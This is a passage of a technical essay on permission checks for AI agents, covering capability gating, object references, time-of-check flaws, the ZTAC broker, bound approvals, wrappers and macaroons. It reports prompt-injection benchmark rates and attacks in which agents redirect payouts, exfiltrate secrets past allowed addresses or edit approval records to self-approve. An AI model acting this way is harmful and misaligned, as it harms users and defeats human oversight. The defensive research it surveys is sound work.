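|---|---|---|---|
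| LangChain / LangGraph | `00ad96c` / `bdb323e` | which tools exist, and usually the types of the arguments | the arguments' values |
| LlamaIndex | v0.14.23, `520aa4e` | which tools exist | the arguments' values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | `0b4961f` (classic), `f54c9e6` (main) | which actions are on a fixed list, and what the API key covers | values such as the amount, customer, payment and redirect address |

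Mellafe Zuvic calls the limits in the third column "capability gating". Gating only controls which tools the model can call, so "capability" does not mean a reference to an object in this term. With gating alone, an agent that has `refund` can call it on any invoice the harness's account can refund.

LangChain, for example, looks up the tool by the name the model produced and runs it with the model's arguments. Developers can attach callbacks that observe each call, but a callback's return value doesn't reliably block it. They can also require human approval, though this isn't the default. Mellafe Zuvic tested LangChain with a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain ran the call against a mock payment system, and the change went through. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote as a remedy, blocked the same call.

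The audit doesn't show how many deployed agents lack this check, because all three projects leave it to the integrator, the developer who builds an application with the framework. The integrator may have put the check inside the tool or in the service behind it. One independent researcher did the audit, tested no live service, and claims no CVE, the standard catalogue entry for a known vulnerability. The audit also didn't cover the internals of Stripe's own remote MCP server.

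Only the application's developer knows which payout account belongs to which merchant, so a framework like LangChain can't supply that rule itself. But it could block any tool that moves money until the developer either supplies a rule for the tool's arguments or explicitly declines to. A forgotten rule would then cause an error on the first test instead of leaving the method unchecked in production.

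Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often models attempt such calls, using a companion benchmark of 27 models. The attacks presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it at a mean rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagship models at 0.189. These rates count sandboxed attempts, not breaches, and the two averages have no confidence intervals. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o-mini, which attempted the action every time, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never did, though some flagship models also had high rates.

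The wording of the attack mattered a great deal. Mistral Large attempted the action at a rate of 0.027 when the injected text only demanded it, and 0.459 when the text tied it to the task. A model that does well against crude attacks may therefore do much worse against a plausible request from "the finance team". Mellafe Zuvic wrote all the test cases, each with a single turn, so the exact rates may not carry over to real support tickets. Still, a company handling thousands of tickets has a reason to choose a cheaper model, and even the flagship models' average rate is far too high for the company to rely on the model instead of a check.

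### How missed checks add up

Suppose the company's API grows to 40 methods, each taking two IDs, such as `moveCredit(from_invoice, to_invoice)`. Every ID needs a check, which makes 80. Suppose also that programmers miss each check with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that all 80 are present is 0.99 multiplied by itself 80 times, so the chance of at least one gap is

1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 0.55, or 55%.

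Now suppose that the reference design has six places in the code that create references, such as the method that opens a ticket and returns its invoice. With the same 1% error rate, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 0.06, or 6%.

To get the broad design down to 6%, the programmers would have to miss only about one check in 1,300. The 1% is an illustration, but the broad design does require more decisions, and the difference grows as methods are added. Each new method with two IDs adds two checks, while a new method on an existing invoice object adds none.

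The independence assumption is unrealistic, because the same people write the checks and often copy them. If all 80 checks use one shared function, which has a 1% chance of being wrong, and nobody forgets to call it, the chance of any gap is 1% instead of 55%. But a mistake in that function makes all 80 checks wrong, so the average number of gaps is still 0.8. Correlated mistakes make an API more likely to have no gaps, but also more likely to have many.

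The calculation also assumes that creating a reference correctly is no harder than writing a check, but it may be harder because the code has to choose the right object and decide which operations to allow on it. The calculation doesn't account for how much damage each mistake does. An error in creating a reference can do more damage than a missed check, because a missed check affects only one argument of one method. If `openTicket` returns an object for the wrong customer's invoice, every method on that object acts on the wrong invoice, and no later check catches it. If it returns an object covering the whole billing service, the agent can reach all 10,000 invoices.

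The reference design's advantage is therefore that the company has fewer places to get right and can review each more carefully. However, it can still be wrong to combine two valid references. An agent might properly hold references to Ada's invoice and another customer's bank account, so `invoice.refundTo(account)` still needs a rule that both belong to the same person.

### Why many companies still check identifiers

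A company can keep IDs and still avoid most forgotten checks by sending every call through one gateway that refuses any method without a rule. A programmer who adds `refundBatch` without writing a rule then gets an error, though it is still possible to write the wrong rule. The strongest form of the ID-based design has a gateway like this, so it is a fairer comparison for references than 40 methods that each do their own checking.

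Central rules are also easy to change. If the finance team lowers the limit from $50 to $30, or freezes refunds on disputed invoices, the new rule applies to the next call from every session. With references, the company has to either make the objects that agents already hold check the new rule or cancel those objects.

ID checks also support auditing by identity. An access list on invoice 204 shows who may refund it, and a log of accounts and calls shows who did. In a reference design, an auditor has to trace who holds references to the invoice and who could get one. But the access list is only useful if the accounts are specific. If the list and every log line show only "support service", the company learns almost nothing about which ticket caused a bad refund.

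The most practical argument is compatibility, since databases and payment providers take IDs. Abdelwahab points out that customers' deployment scripts rely on the way Railway's API works, so the company can't simply replace it. An invoice object in a new reference design will usually call an old `refund(invoice_id, amount)` method, using an account that can refund anything. References can keep the agent from calling that method, but every other program with the account's credentials can still call it.

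### Checking each call against the task

The newer ID-based designs address the service-account problem by comparing each call with the task the agent was given. For example, *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) is designed to stop attacks in which the agent uses the right tool with the wrong argument, such as paying a bill to the attacker's account.

Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and a trusted description of the tools, but no outside content. It writes a set of grants for the task. (Li and colleagues call these grants capabilities, but they are records to compare calls with, and the agent still names objects by ID.) Each grant specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and where each argument must come from:

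- A fixed argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- A derived argument must appear in the output of a particular earlier call in the same session.
- A free argument can have any value.

Ordinary code then compares every call with the grants. For Ada's ticket, a grant could fix the invoice at 204 and allow one use. A call on invoice 205 would fail, and so would a second refund on 204. The amount is harder to restrict, because a fixed value has to match exactly and "up to $50" is a range. The company could leave the amount unrestricted in the grant and enforce the limit in the billing service.

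Text that the agent reads during the task can supply the value for a derived argument, but it can't create a grant. If the agent needs a tool that no grant covers, another model reviews the request and may add a grant for it.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted attacks. With the model Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time without a defence and never with ToolFence. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On a subset of 200 cases, the average time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

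They also removed parts of the system to test what each contributed, using another benchmark and the model Llama 3.3 70B. With no defense, 45.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.1% under the full system. Without the checks on arguments, leaving only the limits on tools, 24.0% succeeded, and the agent completed barely more of its tasks. Limiting the tools alone therefore achieved a little over half of the full system's reduction in successful attacks. Without the reviewer that adds grants, 4.8% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack, down from 44.3%. The initial grants evidently didn't cover some steps the agent needed.

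ToolFence did worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread misleading text over many records. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks still succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the reviewer, which can approve an overly broad grant when a malicious step looks like a necessary part of the work. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of the policy should ever come from a model's output, because an injection that corrupts the call could then corrupt the permission too. These failures support that argument, but the results without the reviewer show the drawback of following it.

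ToolFence poses another problem for customer support because it trusts the user's request. In a separate test, every unauthorized call that its full set of limits let through came from one task, in which the user's request contained the attacker's account number. For a support agent, the request may be a message from the customer whose refund the company wants to limit. If Ada writes "please refund invoice 205", the number comes from the user's request, but a grant based on it would be wrong. The company would have to take the invoice from its own record of the ticket.

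In Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes that people write a permission template for each kind of task, such as a nightly job that may read two ledgers and post a summary to one channel. When a task starts, the system limits the agent to the template permissions that the agent's service and the person or system that started the task both have. The agent can't add to these permissions, and a person who wants to allow more has to start a new task. Tasks of the same kind share a template, so 10,000 refund tickets can use one.

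The system then checks each action's operation, its object and any arguments that affect what the agent can reach. The result can depend on what has already happened. For example, once the agent has read sensitive data, the system can withdraw its access to outside recipients before the data reaches the model. A reference by itself doesn't change with the agent's history, so a reference design would need extra code to do the same. The system also logs the task and the person behind each action, using records from the software around the model instead of the model's output. For the support agent, the log would distinguish actions on Ada's ticket from actions on the thousands of others that the same service handles.

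Silverlock presents an architecture but reports no tests of it. The architecture works only if every call and network connection passes through the checks, and Cloudflare sells services that could perform them. He says the architecture doesn't yet solve the problem of agents shared by people with different permissions. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that has read them for Alice could reveal them in an answer to Bob. Checking Bob's permissions on the next tool call wouldn't prevent this, because the figures are already in the model's input.

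One detail of the design comes close to using references. In Silverlock's example, the agent posts its summary by calling `post_reconciliation_summary(result_id)`. The server creates the ID for a result it has already validated and ties the ID to the current task. The method sends the result only to the finance channel. The model still writes an identifier, but it can't use the method to send anything else or choose another recipient.

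## When the name that was checked is not the object that is used

An API can have every check in place and still act on the wrong object if it approves a name, then looks the name up again in a later step and gets a different object.

### A file path that changes after the check

Suppose a program may open files only inside a directory called `tickets`. An attacker who can write to part of the disk could put a symbolic link there, which redirects anyone who opens it to another path. The program therefore follows every link in the requested path, confirms that the result is inside `tickets`, and then opens that result. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, explains that this isn't enough because the operating system looks the path up twice, once for the check and once for the opening. In between, the attacker can replace part of the path with a link, so the program opens a different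 file from the one it checked, even though both steps work correctly.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Looking the name up once is a better solution than checking faster, which only gives the attacker less time. *OPEN(3P)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual specifies that a file descriptor refers to the file itself. So if the program opens the file first, then checks and reads it through the same descriptor, an attacker gains nothing by changing the path.

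The same idea works for directories. The system call `openat` opens a file relative to a directory that the program already has open, and it exists partly to avoid this race, according to the Linux man page *openat(2)*. Version 1.24 of the programming language Go added `os.Root`, which opens a directory once and then refuses any name that leads outside it. On Unix, `os.Root` continues to refer to the same directory even if someone renames that directory.

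This is still easy to get wrong. Linux has an option that keeps a lookup beneath a given directory, which its developers modelled on a FreeBSD option. According to the Linux manual page *openat2(2)*, a bug made the first implementation of the FreeBSD option "effectively insecure". According to comments in Go's source code, three methods of `os.Root` that change a file's attributes can still, on Unix, act on a link that someone swaps in during the call. A descriptor also settles only which file the program uses, so another program can still change the file's contents.

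### The same gap between an agent's calls

Refunds can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the support agent has a method `refundLatest(customer, amount)` that needs a human's approval. The reviewer sees a $50 refund on Ada's latest invoice, confirms that this is invoice 204, and approves it. Before the harness executes the call, the company bills Ada for another month, as invoice 10,001. The harness looks up her latest invoice again and refunds invoice 10,001, although the call still has the customer and amount that the reviewer approved.

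Agents leave more time for such changes than ordinary programs do, because the model must process each result before producing the next call. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) judged by hand that in 56 of the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two calls, a later call assumes that something read by an earlier call hasn't changed. These are opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. In the tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat service, their GPT-4o agent took an average of 1.70 seconds between two such calls. Merging the two calls into one tool cut this to 0.07 seconds.

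Their other defences were less effective. Rewriting users' requests to discourage risky plans reduced the number of such plans from 55 to 53, and all the defences together reduced the share of runs containing the flaw from 12% to 8%. GPT-4o is an old model, but the opportunities come from the tasks and the tools, so most of them would remain with a better model.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) found only two papers on this flaw in agents. One of them showed it in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent plans an action but before it acts.

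### Five gaps in coding agents

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, argues that many of the exploits disclosed against coding agents in 2025 and 2026 share this cause, and presents a system designed to prevent them, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC). The paper describes five places where the name and the object can come apart:

| What the check reads | What takes effect | Why they can differ |
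|---|---|---|
| a path | the file the operating system opens | links, upper- and lower-case spellings of one name, directories swapped after the check |
| a command's arguments | what the program does with all of them | some options make a command that normally only reads write files or run code |
| a repository's files | code that Git, the version-control program, runs | a repository's configuration can name programs to run, and Git may find a different repository from the expected one |
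| the path of a file the agent writes | a program that another tool runs later | editors and other agents run certain files automatically |
| an approval | the request that executes | the request, or what its names refer to, changes after the review |

In one disclosed case, six coding assistants wrote to a project file that was a link to a file in the user's home directory. Their approval dialogs showed the link's name, so the user unknowingly approved a change to the file in the home directory.

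Argument lists are harder to fix than paths. An interpreter such as Python accepts any program as an argument, so inspecting its arguments cannot make it safe.

Files that other tools run later are hard to protect with a rule that checks names, because the tools often don't depend on those names. Git, for instance, accepts a directory with any name as a repository if it contains the right files. When the developer's editor runs a file that the agent planted, the file runs with the developer's permissions, after the agent's session is over. This resembles what happened to Hardy's compiler, except that the deputy here is a program the agent never called.

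### What ZTAC does with one request

ZTAC runs the agent inside a cell, a process that the operating system's kernel restricts. The cell can't read or write project files, open network connections or start other programs. It can only send requests to a broker, a trusted process that decides which ones to carry out. Commey assumes that the attacker controls everything in the cell, including the model and the software around it.

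Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is a link to `.env`, a file where many projects keep their passwords. The broker handles the request in six stages:

1. Authenticate: it verifies the request's signature, which only this cell can produce, and rejects requests that are old or that it has already seen.
2. Resolve: it follows the link to `.env` and records the file's path and inode number. An inode is the file system's record of a file, and its number stays the same whatever names lead to the file.
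3. Decide: it applies the policy to `.env`, not to `config.txt`. The policy can allow the request, deny it or require approval. By default, reading a likely credential file requires approval.
4. Gate: it holds the request for a human reviewer, who sees a request to read `.env`.
5. Execute: once the reviewer approves and the agent resubmits the request, it starts from the project directory and opens one part of the path at a time, refusing any links. It then compares the inode it has reached with the one it recorded, and fails if they differ.
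6. Record: it writes a signed log entry before the operation and another afterwards. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so later changes to the log are detectable. If the broker can't write the first entry, the operation doesn't run.

The policy's rules refer to files by name, so inode numbers don't help enforce them. A file can have several equal names, called hard links, and the broker can't determine whether any of the other names is sensitive. It therefore requires approval for reading any file with more than one name.

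Writing is less secure than reading because the broker compares the inode in one system call and replaces the file in another. The developer's own editor could interfere between the two calls. Nothing the agent started can, because the broker handles one request at a time and the programs it runs can't leave processes running.

The broker also can't predict everything that Git or Python will do, so it runs every program in a second sandbox generated from the same policy. This sandbox blocks network access and prevents the program from starting other programs. It also denies anything the broker would hold for review, since a running program can't wait for a reviewer. For Git, the broker fixes which repository to use and turns off many settings that can run other code.

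### Approving an object

An approval is also a check, and minutes may pass before the agent uses it. ZTAC ties each approval to the cell, the tool, the exact parameters and the resolved object. When the agent presents the approval, the broker resolves the request again and refuses it if anything has changed. An approval works once and expires after ten minutes. For a Git commit, it also covers the state of the repository, including the changes the agent has selected, so the agent can't get approval for a typo fix and then commit something else. Commey doesn't claim the same guarantee for merges and some other Git operations, because the approval leaves out some of the state they depend on.

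European payment law, in its rules on *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, already requires the code that authorizes a payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. Changing either invalidates the code. A similar approval for the support agent would cover $50 on invoice 204 and couldn't be used on invoice 10,001, even if that had become Ada's "latest invoice".

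Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Execution*, state the general requirement formally. Let *S* be the set of actions that an approval authorizes and *X* the set of actions that the system executes under it. The system is safe if

X ⊆ S,

meaning that every action it executes is one that the approval authorizes. They give two ways to guarantee this. The system can execute from a protected copy of what it checked, or it can check and execute in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

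Zhu and colleagues built four pairs of test cases to show why looking for checks isn't enough. Both cases in each pair checked the same fields, but one was safe and the other wasn't, for example because it reread the data after the check. An auditor who only confirmed that the checks were there would have rated both the same. In tests on released software, five repairs that met the requirement prevented all 60 unauthorized effects tested. Designs that covered only part of the action, or reread it after the check, still let some through.

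An agent can also use the right object after its state has changed. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, and the company then blocks the vendor. The invoice is the same, but the approval is out of date. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties an approval to the current state of the task, so blocking the vendor cancels the approval. EffectMatch also marks the approval as used before acting on it, so a crash can't lead to a second payment under the same approval.

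Tying an approval to an object and its state doesn't cover side effects that the request doesn't mention. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) found such side effects even without an attacker. In 9 of 20 runs, an approved commit included an edit that the user hadn't meant to commit, because a script in the test repository added it. EffectMatch checks for side effects separately, by comparing the lasting changes an operation makes in the part of the system EffectMatch monitors with the changes the application approved. If the database can hold changes for inspection, EffectMatch undoes the operation when it finds an unapproved change, such as a notification that the database adds automatically.

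### How ZTAC did against 74 attacks

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, 10 of which reproduced publicly disclosed incidents, and judged each attack by its actual effects. He also used 46 single operations and 7 longer workflows to measure how much ordinary work an agent could still do.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
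|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC's broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The allowlist, which permits certain commands and hosts and checks paths as text, stopped none of the 10 disclosed incidents. The command sandbox, which Commey modelled on those in commercial coding agents, stopped 4 of them. It lets programs read any file but write only in the project and a temporary directory, and it doesn't restrict the agent process. All 8 attacks that planted a file for another tool to run later got past the sandbox. ZTAC blocked 7 of the disclosed incidents and held the other 3 for review.

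The two attacks that got past ZTAC sent a secret to an address that the policy allowed. One encoded the secret and the other split it across two requests. Better name checking wouldn't have helped, since the data went to the address named in the request.

Without the cell, all ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded, including one in which the agent edited the approval records to approve its own request.

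Commey also removed ZTAC's defences one at a time, or in pairs where two overlapped:

| Defence removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human approval | 18 |
| Path rules in the program sandbox | 7 |
| Resolving names before deciding | 5 |
| Git restrictions and program sandbox together | 5 |
| Authentication | 3 |
| Strict matching of network destinations | 3 |
| Rejection of repeated requests | 2 |
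| Program sandbox alone | 2 |
| Scanning web addresses and headers for secrets | 2 |
| Tying approvals to objects | 2 |
| Git restrictions alone | 1 |
| Link-refusing file lookup and ban on new processes together | 1 |
| Either of those two alone | 0 |

These numbers depend on how many attacks of each kind Commey wrote, so they don't rank the defences by importance. The zeros in the last row mean that two defences each stop the same attack, in which a background process swaps a directory during a read. This attack succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials with both defences removed and never with either one in place.

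The 14 held attacks are stopped only if the reviewer refuses them. Commey used a simulated reviewer and didn't study how real ones behave. The large number of requests sent for human approval is a concern because someone who has already approved a dozen harmless requests that morning might approve the next one without reading it.

Reading 2 out of 74 as a breach rate would also be wrong, because one person wrote both the defence and the attacks, tested them on one small Python project, and didn't run a real agent. The comparison between configurations is more informative, particularly for the disclosed incidents, which other people discovered. But Commey reproduced their mechanisms on his own system and didn't test the actual products.

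### What the checking costs

ZTAC adds little delay. A request that does nothing takes a median of 4.0 milliseconds. Authentication takes about 3.6 of those, mostly to save a record to disk that prevents the request from being replayed. Running a program takes 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than without ZTAC. An agent that spends 1.7 seconds between calls, like the one Lilienthal and Hong timed, wouldn't be noticeably slower. But a busy shared broker could be a bottleneck because it handles only about 300 small file reads a second.

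The bigger drawback is that the agent can no longer do some common work. The three workflows that failed were a build that starts other programs, the creation of a virtual environment (a separate Python installation for one project), and a commit that includes all edited files at once. Programmers do these things every day. The ban on starting other programs is also hard to lift, because a leftover process could change files while the broker is checking the next request. The 46 operations also produced 8 approval prompts, which would add up over a working day.

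### Eight flaws in the checker

While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC itself:

1. Approvals covered the request's parameters but not the object, so a link could point to a different file by the time the agent used the approval.
2. An approval for a commit didn't cover the selected changes, which the agent could replace after the review.
3. The broker checked a path and then opened it by name, leaving time for a directory swap.
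4. The sandbox protected the files inside certain directories but not the directories themselves, so a program could prepare a directory under another name and then rename it.
5. Rules distinguished upper from lower case in the names of new files, but the Mac's file system didn't.
6. A setting meant to stop Git from running an outside program to compare files instead broke ordinary comparisons.
7. The broker copied file names into the sandbox's rules without escaping them, so part of a name could act as a rule.
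8. The broker held reads of files with several names for review, but the program sandbox didn't recognize the extra names.

All but the sixth are gaps between a name and an object, in a system whose designer was looking for such gaps and meant to close them. Commey fixed all eight. He reports that he kept finding new aliases as he extended the attack suite, so there are probably more. Some gaps remain by design. The rules for files that other tools run cover only the tools Commey knows about, and somebody has to add each new one.

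### Looking the name up once

ZTAC's broker has to do all this because it still accepts names. When the agent reads a file, the broker turns the path into an open descriptor, uses it for that request and then discards it. The next request for the same file starts from a path again, so the same mistakes are possible. Commey needed 3,164 lines of trusted code, not counting libraries, to make this safe, and the result still can't run an ordinary build.

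With a true reference, trusted code looks the name up once, when it grants the permission, so `invoice.refund(50)` contains no name that a later step could resolve to a different object. In the first of Commey's flaws, changing the link after the reviewer's approval would have had no effect if that approval had given the agent an open descriptor for the approved file.

Holding a reference doesn't stop the object's state from changing, though. Someone else may have refunded invoice 204 since the session began, so `refund` must check the remaining balance and commit the refund in one step that no other refund can interrupt.

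Coding agents can't avoid using names. They create files that don't exist yet, and they run programs such as Git that look up names themselves. Giving the agent a reference to a whole directory helps, but the agent still has to name the files inside it, which is the problem `os.Root` has to handle. Even ZTAC identifies programs and their working directories by path. References are much easier to use for the support agent's job, because the company knows which invoice a ticket is about before the model reads the ticket.

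## Narrowing, revoking and passing on a permission

A reference to the right invoice can still permit too much. The billing system's invoice object might have methods that void the invoice, change its due date or refund any amount, while company policy allows the agent only a refund of up to $50. So the harness should make a weaker reference from that object and give the agent only that. Security engineers call this attenuation, and the usual way to do it is to put a small object, called a wrapper, in front of the original.

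### A wrapper with one method

```js
function refundOnly(invoice, limit) {
  return {
    async refund(amount) {
      if (typeof amount !== "number" || !(amount > 0 && amount <= limit)) {
        throw new Error("not allowed");
      }
      return invoice.refund(amount);
    }
  };
}

const forAgent = refundOnly(invoice204, 50);
```

The agent gets `forAgent`, which has a single method. The variable `invoice` exists only inside `refundOnly`, and JavaScript doesn't let outside code read it. If the billing team later adds `invoice.writeOff()`, the agent doesn't get that method, because the wrapper exposes only the methods it lists.

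The type check matters if the agent's code runs in the same program. When JavaScript compares an object with a number, it converts the object by calling one of the object's own methods. An attacker's object could return 50 during the wrapper's comparisons and 5,000 when the billing code reads it, so the larger payment would go through.

### Ten refunds of $50

This wrapper limits each call but not the number of calls, so ten calls pay out $500. A counter inside the wrapper would stop that, but only for that wrapper. If the harness makes a new one when Ada replies the next day, or gives one each to two agents, each counter starts at zero and the two wrappers together allow $100. The total has to be in one place that all the wrappers use:

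```js
function makeBudget(total) {
  let left = total;
  return {
    take(amount) {
      if (typeof amount !== "number" || !(amount > 0 && amount <= left)) {
        throw new Error("over budget");
      }
      left -= amount;
    }
  };
}

function refundWithin(invoice, budget) {
  return {
    async refund(amount) {
      budget.take(amount);
      return invoice.refund(amount);
    }
  };
}
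```

Wrappers that share a $50 budget can pay out only $50 in total, however many there are. Each wrapper deducts the money from the budget before it pays. If it paid first, an agent could send ten calls at once and get them all through before the first deduction. But a failed payment still uses up the budget. The wrapper can put the money back if it has confirmation that the payment didn't happen, but after a timeout the payment may have gone through, so the safe choice is to leave the deduction in place.

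A variable in memory also disappears when the program restarts, and a second server wouldn't have access to it. A real budget therefore belongs in the database, most naturally in the invoice's record. The ID-checked `refund` method already reads its running total from there, so references don't save any work in tracking the budget.

Somebody also has to decide what each budget covers, because a separate budget for each invoice still lets losses add up across tickets. If the finance team wants to pay out at most $2,000 a day, the wrappers in all sessions must share a second, daily budget.

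### Facets and membranes

A program can put several wrappers, called facets, around one object, each offering different access. An agent that only drafts replies could get a facet for reading the invoice's amount and status, while the refund agent gets one with `refund`. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by a company that sells code-scanning tools, describes a file system facet that allows only reading, and only in one directory. A wrapper can also combine references. The post gives the example of an object that uses a camera, a location sensor, a clock and a signing key to produce signed photographs, without giving its holder access to the raw camera images.

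A read-only facet fails if the objects it returns aren't read-only. Suppose `reader.customer()` returns the ordinary customer object, which has a method `setBankAccount()`. The agent can then change where Ada's money goes. The last line of `refundOnly` has the same problem. If `invoice.refund` returns the updated invoice, as some libraries do to let programmers chain calls, the agent has the unwrapped invoice after its first refund.

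For one method, the fix is to return a plain string such as "refunded". For a large set of connected objects, programmers use a membrane, a wrapper that also wraps every object that passes through it. With a read-only membrane around the invoice:

- When the agent calls `customer()`, the membrane calls the real method, wraps the customer object under the same read-only rule and returns the wrapped version. A call to `setBankAccount()` on it fails.
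- Numbers and text pass through unchanged. This includes any text that happens to be an access key.
- If the agent passes in a function for the invoice to call on each of its lines, the membrane wraps that function too. Otherwise the invoice would call it with unwrapped line objects.
- If the agent passes a wrapped object back in, the membrane unwraps it, so that the billing code gets the object it expects.

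The membrane still depends on a person who knows the billing system to mark whether each method changes something. Generic code can't determine from the name `getReceipt()` whether the method also emails the customer.

### Switching a reference off

When Ada's ticket closes, the agent should lose access to her invoice. The harness can't reach into the agent's program and delete the reference, but it can arrange in advance for the reference to stop working:

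```js
function makeRevocable(target) {
  let current = target;
  return {
    forwarder: {
      async refund(amount) {
        if (current === null) throw new Error("revoked");
        return current.refund(amount);
      }
    },
    revoke() { current = null; }
  };
}
```

The harness gives the session `forwarder` and keeps `revoke`. Calls to the forwarder reach the invoice until the harness calls `revoke()`, after which they fail. If the session has passed the forwarder to a second agent, that agent loses access too, because it had only the forwarder. To cut off one agent but not the other, the harness has to make a separate forwarder for each.

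Miller and colleagues trace this method to a 1974 thesis by Redell. Critics worried that long chains of forwarders would slow every call, and the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS solved this by storing each chain's destination.

Switching off a forwarder doesn't undo what the agent has already done through it. A refund already under way may still go through, and the agent keeps whatever it has read. Any unwrapped object the agent got through the forwarder also keeps working. This is a good reason to build the switch into a membrane, where it disables all the objects the agent got through the membrane at once.

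If a method reads its access-control list (ACL) on every call, removing a name from the list stops that caller's next call. Semgrep's claim that revocation through a forwarder is immediate, "unlike ACL revocation", therefore doesn't hold for such methods. The real difference is that anyone who holds a reference can pass on a forwarder and later switch it off, even if they can't edit the invoice's access list and the recipient has no account.

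### The claim that capabilities can't be revoked or confined

For decades, many researchers believed that capability systems could neither revoke access nor confine it to chosen programs. Miller and colleagues quote Chander, Dean and Mitchell, who in a 2001 paper called revocation "infeasible" in systems of unforgeable references. They also quote Karger's 1988 thesis on the "fundamental inability" of such systems to solve the confinement problem, although Karger describes in the same thesis how KeyKOS solved it.

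Miller and Shapiro blame the critics' mistake on analyses that looked only at the graph of who has access to what. Such a graph shows that the session can reach the forwarder and that the forwarder can reach the invoice, but not that the forwarder's code can stop passing calls on. The critics are right, as Miller and colleagues concede, that nobody takes the agent's reference away. The agent still holds the forwarder, but the forwarder has become useless.

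The most influential argument against confinement came from Boebert in 1984. He considered a system with a public and a secret level, in which secret programs may read public files but must not write to them. As Miller and colleagues retell it, the attack has three steps:

1. Alice, a public program, holds a reference that permits writing to a public file. She stores a copy of this reference in the file itself.
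2. Bob, a secret program, reads the file, as the rules allow, and so obtains the reference.
3. Bob reads a secret and writes it to the public file.

Step 1 works only if programs can store references wherever they can store data. Nearly all capability systems prevent this. Their kernel or programming language separates writing a reference from writing data, so the system can block references from passing between levels. Bob would then read only data from the file. According to Miller and colleagues, a formal proof published in 2000 confirmed that a system that controls the two kinds of transfer separately can enforce confinement.

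Miller and colleagues suspect that the belief came from the popular comparison of capabilities to keys. People can copy a key and give it to anyone, and a lock doesn't identify who is holding it. They accept that both objections hold for capabilities that work this way. This concession matters because most credentials that companies exchange over the internet today are copyable strings.

### Passing a permission to another organisation

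Suppose the company hires a contractor to answer support tickets at night. The contractor runs its own agents and wants to give each one permission to refund a single invoice. With macaroons, it can make the narrower tokens itself instead of asking the company's billing service for a separate one each time. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed these tokens for services that share access across organisations (*Macaroons*, 2017, first presented in 2014).

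A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and produces a short value. Anyone with the key can compute the value, but nobody can feasibly work back from the value to the key. The billing service holds a secret key K and computes

sig₀ = HMAC(K, id)

and each further caveat uses the previous signature as its key:

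sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ).

Suppose the billing service gives the contractor a macaroon with the identifier `night-17`, the signature sig₀ and permission to refund any invoice. (In practice it would add caveats of its own, such as an expiry date.) The contractor narrows it for the agent on Ada's ticket:

| Signature | Computation | Who can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| sig₀ | HMAC(K, "night-17") | the billing service |
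| sig₁ | HMAC(sig₀, "invoice = 204") | anyone with sig₀ |
| sig₂ | HMAC(sig₁, "amount <= 50") | anyone with sig₁ |

The agent receives the identifier, the text of both caveats and sig₂, but not sig₀ or sig₁. When it asks for a refund, the billing service uses the identifier to look up K, recomputes the chain over the listed caveats and compares the result with sig₂. It then checks that the request satisfies each caveat.

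The agent can add a restriction, for instance before passing the token to a helper. It computes HMAC(sig₂, "time < 17:00") and uses the result as the new signature, without contacting anyone. To remove "amount <= 50" or change the 50 to 5,000, it would need sig₁, which it can't work out from sig₂. To remove only "invoice = 204", it would need HMAC(sig₀, "amount <= 50"), but it doesn't have sig₀. Appending "amount <= 5000" has no effect because every caveat must hold. The service treats a caveat it doesn't recognize as false, so a misspelled restriction blocks the request.

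The caveat on the amount, too, only limits each call, so the agent can request ten refunds of $50. A macaroon doesn't change when it is used, so it can't hold a running total, and the billing service still has to keep track of the budget.

A caveat can also require proof from another organisation. The contractor could add one requiring its own ticket system to confirm that Ada's ticket is still open. This caveat contains a new key, encrypted once for the ticket system and once for the billing service. Before requesting the refund, the agent asks the ticket system for confirmation and gets back a second macaroon, signed with that key and valid for perhaps a minute. The billing service can verify this macaroon without contacting the ticket system.

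Unlike a live reference, a macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it, though a caveat can limit it to one network address or a few seconds. It is also harder to revoke, because there is no forwarder to switch off and its signature stays valid. The company can wait for the token to expire, but to cancel it sooner, the billing service has to check stored records when the token arrives. Birgisson and colleagues suggest a database of valid or cancelled tokens, or a counter that the service raises to invalidate older tokens. If the service stores K in a database, deleting K cancels every token derived from `night-17` at once. To cancel only one agent's token, the service can list its final signature, but it must compare that list with every signature in an arriving token's chain, because the agent can get a new final signature by adding a harmless caveat.

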